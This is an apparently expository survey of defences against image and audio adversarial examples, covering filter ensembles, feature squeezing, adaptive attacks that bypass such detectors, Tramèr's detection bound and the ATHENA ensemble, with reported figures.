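ImageNet-C includes such corruptions. Its usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better and AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. A single ResNet-50 scored 76.2, a deep ensemble of eight scored 70.4, and eight networks with different middle domains scored 67.9. So about two thirds of the improvement came from having eight networks and one third from giving them different versions of the picture. On clean pictures, the single network had an error of 24.4% and both ensembles had about 21.5%. This experiment averaged the paths' probabilities and used no sigma training, so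 it is evidence for using different filters but not for weighting by uncertainty in classification.

### One specialist for each end of the spectrum

Two networks may be enough if they have opposite weaknesses. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, average the predictions of a network that resists high-frequency corruptions and one that resists low-frequency corruptions. Both networks receive the unfiltered image and differ only in their training.

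The low-frequency specialist gets extra training on pictures with altered contrast. Unlike the artificial fog noise that Yin and colleagues tried, this improved accuracy on real members of the family, including the benchmark's fog and frost, without raising the error on clean pictures. The high-frequency specialist gets extra training on noise and blur, together with a penalty on the output x of its first layer:

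TV(x) = Σ |x_p − x_q|, summed over all pairs p, q of horizontal or vertical neighbours

This sum, the total variation, is large when neighbouring values differ a lot. Penalising it stops isolated specks from causing strong responses in the first layer that would disturb all the later layers.

On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, Saikia and colleagues tested several pairs, all of which had also trained with AugMix, a method that blends randomly transformed copies of a picture:

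| Pair of networks | Error on clean pictures | Mean error on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Both with AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both with noise, blur and contrast added | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| Noise and blur for one, contrast for the other | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same, with the penalty for the first network | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Most of the gain came from the added training. Dividing that training between two specialists contributed only 0.6 points by itself, and the penalty contributed another 2.5. On the full ImageNet-C, with stronger basic training, the specialists reached an mCE of 47.9, compared with 51.9 for two similarly trained networks and 53.6 for one.

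The specialists also did better on photographs of traffic in real bad weather, misclassifying 14.5% of the objects, compared with 16.2% for the ordinary pair. When the networks also had to locate the objects, the specialists had a higher detection score than the ordinary pair in snow (33.4 versus 24.2) but a lower one in fog (24.9 versus 25.4) and rain (24.9 versus 26.2).

Many networks normalise their internal signals with averages stored during training. Recomputing those averages on the corrupted pictures takes less computation than using two specialists, and it lowered a single network's mCE to 45.4, better than the two specialists achieved without this step. The specialists reached 41.2 when their averages were also recomputed. This step requires a supply of pictures with the new corruption, but not their labels.

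### Averaging copies through an existing model

Training eight networks, or even two, takes a lot of compute. Test-time augmentation instead runs several transformed copies of the image through one existing model and combines the predictions. Recent results are mixed.

One favourable result comes from conformal prediction, in which a classifier outputs a set of labels meant to include the true one with a chosen probability. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) reports that test-time augmentation made these sets smaller for every corruption tested on ImageNet pictures, without making them miss the true label more often.

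*Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called Zero on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Methods of this kind typically make 63 altered copies of a picture and combine the model's most confident predictions. Zero raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.2% on CIFAR-10-C, lowered it from 31.8% to 29.5% on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, and barely changed it on ImageNet-C. With Zero, a test run on CIFAR-10 took nearly nine minutes instead of 17 seconds.

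Deng and colleagues attribute the failures to a shared cause, which is that corruption makes CLIP favour certain classes whatever the picture shows. Cropping or rotating a noisy picture doesn't remove the noise, so all the copies are biased towards the same classes. Combining them increased this bias on 11 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Choosing the most confident copies can make the problem worse, because the corruption itself may produce the confidence. Their alternative cuts a batch of pictures into patches and shuffles them into images that keep the corruption but contain no recognisable object. It then subtracts a multiple of these images' average features from the features of each real picture. This raised accuracy on all three sets, by 1.6 to 2.6 points, and added about a second to the run.

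The effect of averaging also varies by corruption. In *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025), a similar method called VTE raised a larger CLIP model's accuracy on low-contrast ImageNet images from 35.1% to 44.4% but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 27.4% to 23.2%. With a smaller CLIP model on CIFAR-10-C, VTE raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 35.5% to 47.6%, so the type of corruption alone isn't enough to predict whether averaging will help.

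The transformations can themselves reduce accuracy. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, averaged predictions over up to 100 flipped, rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of small medical images. With 50 copies, accuracy fell for 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop was from 87.0% to 55.4%, for a ResNet-18 on pathology images. Majority voting and weighting by confidence did about as badly as plain averaging. The images were uncorrupted and only 28 pixels on each side, and the networks had trained without such transformations, so the experiment shows the harm from unfamiliar filters more than the effect of averaging. Replacing the original with a single transformed copy lowered accuracy by up to 43 points, and averaging recovered some of the loss. Yeo and colleagues avoid the problem by training each network on the version of the image that it will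 receive.

### What carries over to an attacker

Yeo and colleagues also attacked their system with an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method. With changes limited to 8 brightness steps, the average error for surface directions was 0.130 for a single network, 0.134 for a deep ensemble and 0.104 for the merged paths. So, as with natural corruptions, combining networks that received different versions of the picture worked better than combining networks that received the same one. The filters are deterministic and differentiable, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the lower error. But a network adversarially trained against the same attack had an error of only 0.055.

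Matching filters to corruptions does not carry over to adversarial perturbations. A low-pass filter works against noise because much of the noise's energy is in the high frequencies, but an attacker can put the perturbation at other frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations of an ordinary model were spread over all frequencies, and that the model was sensitive to nearly all of them. They therefore expect JPEG compression, and any other defence that only removes high frequencies, to fail against a determined search for perturbations. On ImageNet, adding a single strong wave of a suitable frequency could reduce accuracy to below 10% without using gradients, while leaving the objects recognisable.

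Merging by uncertainty also gives the attacker a second target, the uncertainty estimates. Halving the uncertainty b of a wrong path quadruples its weight relative to the others, so a perturbation that makes one path both wrong and confident could cause it to outweigh seven good ones. In the attack by Yeo and colleagues, weighting by uncertainty still did better than a plain average. But at a limit of 8 the attack took only ten steps, and a longer search aimed at the uncertainties might do more damage.

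## Feature squeezing: detecting attacks by disagreement between filters

Detecting an attack requires less of the filters than recovering the right label, because the system can raise an alarm if even one filter changes the model's answer. In 2017 Xu and colleagues built feature squeezing on this idea. They reasoned that pictures contain much more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the extra detail.

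They chose filters for two opposite kinds of attack. Rounding the colours (colour-depth reduction) removes small changes to many pixels, and median smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system runs one model on the original picture and on each filtered copy, then calculates

score = max over filters g of Σₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(g(x))|

where pₖ(x) is the probability that the model gives to class k. The sum is the L1 distance between two lists of probabilities. It is 0 when the lists are identical and 2 when the model is certain of one class before filtering and of another class afterwards. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system flags the picture. Otherwise it returns the label for the unfiltered picture.

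Suppose a model knows only three classes, and an attacker has turned a horse into a "dog" by changing a few pixels a lot:

| Picture | Version | Horse | Dog | Cat | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unfiltered | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Clean | Colours rounded | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Clean | Median filter | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Attacked | Unfiltered | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | |
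| Attacked | Colours rounded | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Attacked | Median filter | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.68 |

The clean picture scores 0.24 and the attacked one 1.68. Xu and colleagues' threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the system flags only the attacked picture. To reach that threshold, filtering has to move 57% of the probability from some classes to others. Rounding failed completely here, but this doesn't affect the result because the system uses the maximum score across the filters. Using the maximum also causes false alarms, because a clean picture is scored by whichever filter damages it most. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of clean pictures exceeded it. This requires no adversarial examples, which is an advantage when the attack is unknown.

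### Detection rates against static attacks

Xu and colleagues tested up to eleven attacks per dataset, none of which was adapted to the filters. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. For the two colour datasets, they added a third filter, which averages similar patches from a wider area of the picture.

| Dataset | Attacks detected by best single filter | Attacks detected by combination | Clean pictures flagged by combination |
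|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.3% | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.6% | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 81.6% | 85.9% | 8.3% |

On MNIST the two filters complemented each other as planned. Rounding pixels to black or white caught 98% of the adversarial examples from an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method, but only 56% of those from an L0 attack by Carlini and Wagner. The median filter caught 28% of the first group and at least 82% of the second, and the two filters together caught 98% and at least 91%. On CIFAR-10, however, adding two more filters to the median filter raised the detection rate by less than a percentage point.

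The combination did worst against the simplest attack, the one-step fast gradient sign method. It caught only 21% of that method's examples on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet, but nearly all those from Carlini and Wagner's much more sophisticated attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cruder method makes larger changes, which their filters can't undo. Their follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), adds that Carlini and Wagner's attacks are easy to filter out partly because they change the picture as little as possible.

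An attacker can try to beat the detector by changing the picture more. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) did this with existing attacks, without modelling the filters. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for how far the wrong class must lead the others before the search counts as successful. Raising it increased the share of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that were misclassified without being flagged from 32% to 96%, and the average L2 change from 0.27 to 1.42. That is still less than the 1.74 that results from moving every colour value by 8 steps, although the largest change to a single value averaged 33 steps. On MNIST, the same approach raised the success rate from 0% to 87%, and a related attack reached 97%.

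### An attacker who knows the filters

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences can add up to a strong one when the attacker knows all of them. They sampled 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those that the model already got wrong, and searched for the smallest L2 change that would defeat the defence. Their search minimises

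‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′)

where x′ is the altered picture, J is a penalty that falls as the model moves towards a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between the two.

The median filter was easy to include because gradients pass through it. Rounding blocks gradients, so He and colleagues ran the search on the model without rounding and checked after each step whether the rounded picture also fooled the model. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful picture closest to the original.

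The attack on the full detector ran two copies of the model in parallel, one on the picture itself and one on its smoothed version, and followed both gradients equally. The rounded version did not guide the search but did count towards the detector's score. The attack kept only pictures that the model misclassified and that scored below 0.3076, the threshold from an early version of feature squeezing.

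The attack succeeded on every image, with these average L2 changes:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2×2 pixels | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, an attacker had to change the picture 23% more to beat the combination than to beat colour reduction alone. Median smoothing added almost nothing to either model's resistance, and with a window of 5×5 pixels the MNIST model was easier to fool than with no filter (0.612). On CIFAR-10, the pictures that beat the detector had an average score of 0.168, which made them look less suspicious than the clean originals, which averaged 0.225.

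### How two filters can look weaker than one

Every distance in the table is an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful perturbation. A search that finds a perturbation of size 0.945, for example, proves only that the smallest one is no larger than that. The CIFAR-10 column therefore doesn't prove that adding a filter to colour reduction made the system easier to defeat, even though it seems to show this.

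The score shows that the bound for colour reduction was loose. If a picture scores below 0.3076, rounding its colours can reduce the wrong class's lead over the true class by at most 0.3076, so a wrong class that leads by more than that before rounding still leads afterwards. Except where the lead was smaller, every picture that beat the combined detector would therefore also have beaten colour reduction alone, at an average distance of 0.601. The search against colour reduction missed these pictures, perhaps because it had no gradient from the smoothed branch to steer it towards broad changes that survive rounding.

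He and colleagues' appendix shows how much the bound depends on the search method. A second technique, which searches only among pictures whose colours are already rounded, also succeeded against colour reduction on every image, but its changes averaged about 7.5 on MNIST and 2.32 on CIFAR-10. An evaluator who tried only this technique would have thought the filter about twice as strong.

Xu and colleagues replied in the 2018 version of their paper. Their final MNIST detector used a different model from the one that He and colleagues had attacked, and a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier one. The same attack succeeded against this detector on 68% of the images when any wrong label would do, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker had to produce a particular label. Choosing the cutoff between black and white at random reduced the 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for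 three possible cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%.

Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit, which often produced odd-looking digits. When they capped the change to any pixel at 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, the success rate fell to 1% or less. Sharma and Chen used the new thresholds, but their successful MNIST attacks also changed some pixels by far more than 0.3, so their results don't answer this objection for digits. The objection is much weaker for colour pictures. Xu and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 Sharma and Chen's iterated gradient attack got past the detector every time with an average L∞ change of 0.07, about 18 brightness steps.

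### Specialists and unrelated detectors

He and colleagues also attacked two ensembles that don't use filters. Abbasi and Gagné had proposed one of them, specialists+1, earlier in 2017. It has a generalist network and, for each class, two specialists. One specialist is trained only on the classes most often confused with that class under attack, and the other only on the remaining classes. When the networks disagree about a picture, the ensemble's confidence is low, and the system can reject the picture.

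With ten digits, exactly ten specialists cover any target label, one from each pair, so an attacker who wants a unanimous vote must fool eleven networks. He and colleagues added up the penalties for all eleven and again succeeded on every image. The average change was 2.50, 81% more than for a single network. It was only 1.86 for the 33 images whose target label was one that attacks often produce for that digit. The specialists were therefore weakest against the confusions that Abbasi and Gagné had designed them around.

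The other ensemble combined three detectors not designed to work together. Gong and colleagues' detector is a classifier trained to tell clean pictures from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues' does the same using the model's internal signals, and Feinman and colleagues' measures how unusual the signals in the last hidden layer are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had already shown how to bypass ten detection methods, including these three, one at a time. He and colleagues' ensemble flagged a picture if any of the three detectors did. To attack all three together, He and colleagues treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, whose score exceeds all the others exactly when at least one detector flags the picture. An ordinary attack that avoids this class therefore avoids all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change rose only from 0.11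 without detectors to 0.18 with all three.

To find out why the detectors added so little, He and colleagues made adversarial examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two:

| Attack made against | Fools Gong | Fools Metzen | Fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman and colleagues' detector is nearly redundant, since almost everything that fools one of the other two fools it too. But transfer only partly explains why combining the three detectors helped little. Examples made against Feinman's detector fooled each of the others only about a fifth of the time, and Gong's and Metzen's detectors shared only about half of their failures. A defender measuring these rates might reasonably have expected the combination to help, but the attacker searched for a perturbation that fools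 all three detectors, and one existed close to every picture.

### What the result proves about ensembles

He et al. conclude that combining weak defences isn't sufficient to make a strong one. One convincing failure would be enough to show this, and they have three. These failures don't establish that ensembles fail in general. The filter experiment covers two filters and one shared model, on small pictures. Athalye et al. cite the result for the claim that ensembles of defences are usually not much stronger than their strongest part, but three cases are limited evidence for "usually". In each case, attackers did have to change the input more to fool the combination than to fool an undefended model. The experiments can't rule out that many more filters, or filters with less in common, would force still larger changes. They also didn't include any component that was strong by itself.

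A more general limit comes from Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a detector labels a clean picture x correctly and, for every picture within distance ε of x, either gives the right label or raises an alarm. This detector can be turned into a classifier that withstands perturbations up to ε/2 without ever abstaining:

1. Take a perturbed picture x̂, at most ε/2 from x. If the detector accepts it, return its label.
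2. If the detector rejects it, search for any picture x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and return the label of x′.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument holds for any number of filters and any way of combining them.

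Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. If feature squeezing's ImageNet results held against all attacks, its robust accuracy would be at least 67% at an L2 distance of 1.0. The theorem would then imply a classifier with 67% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.5, where the best model Tramèr compared it with reached 54%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied a similar improvement. The claims could still be true, because the implied classifiers would be slow, and a slow classifier might conceivably be more robust than any fast one. But researchers know of no way to gain robustness from slowness alone, and most of these detectors had been tested only against static attacks. Tramèr also proves the converse, so the option to abstain roughly doubles the perturbation that a system can withstand. Any further robustness in a defence that detects attacks by disagreement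 has to come from the same sources as in any robust classifier.

### Six ways to process a recording

The disagreement test can be used wherever a filter preserves the meaning, including on rewritten prompts for a language model. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, applied it to a network that recognises single spoken words. The attack, from earlier work by Alzantot and colleagues, alters a recording by trial and error, without gradients, until the network outputs the wrong word the attacker chose.

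Rajaratnam and colleagues passed each recording through six filters. Four were compression formats: MP3 and AAC, which are common for music, and Speex and Opus, which are common for internet calls. A band-pass filter removed sounds outside the range of speech, and the last filter shifted the sound between stereo channels and lengthened it by 1%. If a filter changed the recognised word, it cast a vote for "adversarial". They compared three main ways to combine the filters:

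- Majority voting flags a recording if at least three of the six filters vote against it, so a tie counts as an alarm.
- Learned-threshold voting picks the number of votes that works best on training examples, which turned out to be two.
- L1 scoring uses the largest distance between outputs, as in feature squeezing.

In the results, recall is the share of adversarial recordings that a method flagged, precision is the share of flagged recordings that were adversarial, and F1 combines the two.

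| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 40.6% | 97.3% | 0.573 |
| MP3 | 70.7% | 93.7% | 0.806 |
| Speex (best single filter) | 88.5% | 93.7% | 0.910 |
| Majority voting | 88.1% | 96.1% | 0.919 |
| Learned-threshold voting | 91.2% | 93.5% | 0.924 |
| L1 scoring | 92.4% | 76.9% | 0.840 |

The best vote beat Speex alone by only 0.014. The comparison isn't exact, because Rajaratnam and colleagues tested single filters on 3,600 recordings and the ensembles on half of them. L1 scoring did worse than Speex because it raised many more false alarms. Rajaratnam and colleagues also trained decision trees on all the branches' outputs. The best tree caught 94.4% of the attacks, but its precision was 88.3%.

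Half of the test recordings were adversarial, so the precision figures are higher than they would be in use. A precision of 93.5% here means the system flagged about 6% of the clean recordings. If only one recording in a thousand were adversarial, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be genuine.

Rajaratnam and colleagues found that the attacks that escaped learned-threshold voting had more of their perturbation at low frequencies, where speech lies and where a filter can't remove much without damaging the words. An attacker could aim for this range. The network recognised 92.7% of the clean recordings that the system accepted, but only 40.4% of the clean ones that it flagged. So disagreement between the filters is also a sign that the network is unsure of an ordinary recording, and a designer could use it for that even when there are no attacks.

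They did not test an adaptive attack, and warned, citing He and colleagues, that one might get past their ensembles. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, ran such tests on a system that transcribes whole sentences, using one filter at a time. Their detector compares the transcripts of the original and filtered recordings letter by letter. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes both transcripts match a target phrase t, by minimising

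ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t)

where g is the filter and ℓ measures how far the transcript is from the target. Against resampling, rounding and frequency filtering, this reduced the detector to 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, with little added noise. Two other filters held up better. One reduces the sound to its energy in frequency bands spaced like those of human hearing, and the other describes it with a simple model of the vocal tract. Both then rebuild the recording from this description. At the same limit on the perturbation, detection accuracy was still 95.5% and 86.0%. Hussain and colleagues did break both filters, but needed noise more than six times as strong as for any of the simpler filters, and people could hear it.

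One well-chosen filter thus added more protection against an adaptive attacker than the 2018 vote had added over Speex against a static one. Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech is harder to attack than pictures because the perturbation must produce the right letters at every moment of the recording, before and after filtering. Gradients also have to pass through a long calculation in these two filters, so a better search might succeed with quieter noise. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022), which studied systems that identify speakers, found that most randomised audio filters withstood adaptive attacks in the black-box setting, which is easier for the defender.

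### Perturbations made to survive the filters

For images, attackers can now build resistance to a whole set of filters into the search. Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, considered a system in which three ImageNet networks vote and two must agree. Their attack finds a perturbation r that minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ(x + r), t) + Σⱼ Σᵢ ℓ(fᵢ(gⱼ(x + r)), t) + k‖r‖²

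where the fᵢ are the three networks, the gⱼ are the filters, t is the label that the attacker wants and k sets how heavily the size of r counts. As in EOT, the attack redraws the filters' settings, such as the angle of a rotation, at every step. The resulting picture fools all three networks with and without filtering. No branch disagrees with any other, and a detector based on disagreement has nothing to detect.

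Nesti and colleagues counter this by adding a fixed pattern to every picture before filtering. They compute this "defense perturbation" from adversarial examples that survive the filters, to make them fragile again, and report that the filters can then detect them. But the method assumes that the attacker doesn't know the pattern. An attacker who did could include it in the formula as one more fixed step. BUZz, which requires a unanimous vote among branches, also relies on keeping its transformations secret.

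*AEGIS* (2026) describes a growing body of work on detectors of this kind, which exploit the instability of adversarial examples under harmless transformations. It criticises most of this work for relying on a few measures of instability and ignoring what the picture shows. Testing standards have changed more than the basic idea. *GraphRectify* (2026), which presents a detector based on a network's internal signals, notes that adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that looked reliable against static attacks. Its final tests use attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together.

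## ATHENA: a vote among dozens of transformations

He and colleagues found that combining two filters added little protection against an attacker who knew both. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, tested whether dozens of filters would do better by building ensembles of up to 72 branches. They argue that even weak attackers can get around a small set of weak defences, and want a defence that assumes nothing about the attack. Any one branch may fail often, but they expect a large and varied set to contain enough branches that succeed.

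### Branches and voting rules

For each branch, Meng and colleagues applied one transformation to all the training pictures and trained a new classifier on them. They made 72 branches for MNIST but only 22 for CIFAR-100, because of the computation required. The transformations include quarter turns, flips, small shifts, stretching, added noise, several kinds of denoising, JPEG compression, colour reduction, edge detection and a cartoon effect. They also include erosion and dilation, which thin and thicken the bright shapes in a picture. Separate training makes drastic filters usable, since a classifier trained only on upside-down digits can recognise them.

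They compare four main rules for combining the branches. Two are majority voting and averaging, either of the branches' probabilities or of the raw scores from which the networks compute them. The other two are less common:

- Random choice uses one branch, drawn anew for each picture. Its expected error is the average error of all the branches, so it serves as a baseline.
- Top-two majority voting counts each branch's two most probable labels. If one branch ranks "dog" first and "horse" second, another ranks "cat" first and "horse" second, and a third ranks "horse" first, then "horse" gets three votes and wins.

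### Does variety help?

Different branches fail on different pictures. In one example, the branch that turns pictures upside down misclassified a digit altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), but the dilation branch classified it correctly. The dilation branch also resisted five other attacks on the same digit.

To test variety more systematically, Meng and colleagues compared random sets of mixed transformations with sets made only of shifts or only of rotations. The error usually fell as they added branches, and the mixed sets usually had the lowest error. On CIFAR-100, their error was at least 20% lower than the next best set's. Sets of a single type were less predictable. On MNIST, both shifts and rotations worked against every attack except one by Carlini and Wagner. On CIFAR-100, rotations didn't work well, and shifts did better against that same attack.

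Another useful control would be 22 networks trained on the same unfiltered pictures from different random starting weights. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet-C, such an ensemble accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. The sets of shifts come close to this control, because a shifted photograph contains almost the same information as the original. They had higher error on CIFAR-100, which is reasonable evidence that the mixture itself helps, at least against these attacks.

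Meng and colleagues also propose a measure of diversity for K branches:

ψ = min |Sᵢ| − |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_K|

Here Sᵢ is the set of test pictures that branch i classifies correctly. The measure ψ is high when even the weakest branch is often right but all the branches are right together on few pictures. Ensembles became more diverse by this measure as they grew from 2 to 14 branches. Over the same range, the error of the worst of five random ensembles fell from 50% to 26% against one setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack. But the rise in ψ is partly built into the formula. Adding a branch can't enlarge the overlap, so ψ can't fall unless the new branch is weaker than all the others. Choosing filters by the correlation between their errors is a more direct approach.

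The type of classifier also matters. Meng and colleagues built a second MNIST ensemble from linear support vector machines, simpler classifiers that separate classes with flat boundaries. On the strongest examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack, every neural-network branch was more than 90% accurate, but only 6 of the 71 support vector machines reached 90%. Some branches still worked, so the coverage condition probably held for most pictures, but too few worked for majority voting to succeed.

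### Attacks that ignore the ensemble

In the main tests, Meng and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier and then showed the resulting pictures to the ensemble. They counted errors only on pictures that the ordinary classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. They compared the ensemble with an adversarially trained model and with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label.

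The CIFAR-100 experiments used six attacks at five strengths each. One attack, JSMA, changes a few pixels that strongly influence the model's output. At one JSMA setting, a randomly chosen branch misclassified 52.25% of the pictures and the adversarially trained model misclassified 50.4%. Averaging the scores of all 22 branches reduced the error to 34.64%. On their own, more than 69% of the branches did worse than the adversarially trained model, so the branches must have largely failed on different pictures or chosen different wrong labels.

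The ensembles beat both rival defences in most of these tests, but at the highest strength of four attacks, the best ensemble was 2 to 4 percentage points behind the best rival. Two of these attacks had an L∞ limit of 0.015, about 4 brightness steps, the same limit Meng and colleagues had used for adversarial training. So the ensemble lost its lead at half the usual limit of 8 steps, even though the attacks did not take the ensemble into account.

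Static tests of this kind also favour any classifier that differs from the one under attack. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019) illustrate this especially clearly in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*. They protected MobileNet, a small ImageNet classifier, with two layers of redundancy. The first layer combines MobileNet's answers for three filtered copies of the picture, one smoothed with a median filter and two rotated by a few degrees. The second uses other networks to check the answer. They chose these networks for high accuracy and a low kappa statistic, which measures how much two classifiers agree beyond chance.

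The table gives results for 100 pictures that MobileNet had classified correctly. The last column is the plain average over ten attacks, all aimed at MobileNet. The figures for combinations of filters or networks are success rates under Wei and colleagues' definition, which also counts attacks that the system flags but can't repair.

| Defence | FGSM | Average over ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% |
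| Best single filter (rotation by 6 degrees) | 33% | 70% |
| Three filters combined | 53% | 83% |
| Best single other network, no filter | 86% | 90% |
| Three other networks, no filter | 94% | 95% |
| Rotation followed by three other networks | 89% | 95% |

Replacing MobileNet with another ordinary network, without any filter, worked better than combining three filters. This was because the attacks were aimed at a different model, not because the replacement was robust. When other networks were used for the check, rotating the picture first didn't help on average. Wei and colleagues attribute the other networks' remaining errors to attacks transferring between models.

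In a companion paper, *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019) observe that when one adversarial example fools several models, it often pushes them towards different wrong labels. That makes voting effective against examples aimed at a single model. They add that attackers can optimise one example against several models at once, that such examples transfer better, and that these attacks have made existing defences fail badly. Their own preliminary results concern attackers who don't know the ensemble.

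ATHENA's branches are also separately trained networks, so its results against static attacks reflect both the filtering and the use of images designed to fool a different model.

### Imitations and queries

In the black-box tests, the attacker targeted the ensemble itself but couldn't see inside it. Meng and colleagues used 12 of the CIFAR-100 branches and averaged their probabilities.

In one attack, the attacker trained a copy of the ensemble on its outputs for 1,000 to 5,000 images, then crafted adversarial examples against the copy. Meng and colleagues ran the same attack on an undefended model and compared how often the examples transferred from the copy to the original. For small perturbations, 7.8% transferred to the ensemble and 11.4% to the undefended model. For larger ones, the rates were 60.2% and 72.2%, so most still worked against the ensemble. Averaged over all the settings,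 the ensemble reduced transfer by about a quarter.

Another attacker used HopSkipJump, which starts from a misclassified picture and moves it towards the original using only the labels that the system returns. With 100 to 5,000 queries per picture, the average L2 change it found against the ensemble was 1.4 to 16 times as large as against the undefended model. The ratio rose with the number of queries because the search kept finding smaller changes for the undefended model but made much less progress against the ensemble. As in He and colleagues' experiments, these distances are only upper bounds, so smaller successful perturbations may exist.

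### An attack on one branch at a time

The main white-box attack targets a majority vote among the 22 CIFAR-100 branches. It works greedily:

1. Pick a branch that the picture doesn't yet fool.
2. Compute one FGSM step against that branch, moving each colour value by 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness steps), and add it to the picture.
3. Stop if the total change is now over the limit. Otherwise, test the remaining branches and cross off those that give a wrong label.
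4. Repeat until enough branches are crossed off to defeat the vote.

The limit applies to ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, the L2 size of the change divided by that of the picture. Meng and colleagues attacked 500 pictures at ten limits. These are the results at the two extremes:

| Limit | Pictures misclassified | Branches fooled, on average | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4% | about 1 of 22 | under 2 seconds |
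| 0.275 | 71.8% | 18 of 22 | 34 seconds |

For a picture in which every colour value is at half brightness, the lower limit allows each value to change by about 6 steps and the higher one by about 35. So the attack largely defeated the ensemble, but only with changes that people can see. Meng and colleagues emphasise that these pictures take a lot of computation to make and are easy to detect. However, each picture takes half a minute to make, and the attacker can reuse it. The evidence for detection comes from MNIST, where a detector caught 89.8% of the white-box examples. That detector builds on code by Feinman and colleagues, whose method Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed in 2017. The greedy attack is also not designed to evade the detector.

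The low error at the smallest limit is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack is weak. Each FGSM step changes the half-bright picture by 0.02, so a limit of 0.05 allows two steps in the same direction, or about six in unrelated directions, against 22 branches. Each step follows the gradient of one branch and may undo progress against another. The attack doesn't retest branches it has already fooled, so any that recover go undetected. It also never reduces or redirects earlier steps, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly adjusts the whole perturbation within the limit. At the smallest limit, the attacked pictures fooled an undefended classifier about as rarely as they fooled the ensemble.

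*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes FGSM as a lower bound on attack strength, so a model that fails against it can't be robust, but resisting it proves little. The paper names PGD with several random starting points as the standard reference attack for L∞ limits, and also lists AutoAttack, a fixed set of four complementary attacks that needs no tuning. ATHENA's 71.8% error is therefore informative, while its 7.4% error mostly reflects how little the attack could do within that limit.

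Meng and colleagues also ran a stronger attack based on expectation over transformation (EOT), which follows the average gradient of all the branches that the attacker knows:

maximise (1/K) Σᵢ E[log fᵢ(y_t | t(x′))]

Here K is the number of known branches, y_t is the attacker's target label, and t is a random rotation, shift or addition of noise. On CIFAR-100, the attack succeeded more often as K rose from a fifth of the branches to all of them, and the perturbations did not get larger.

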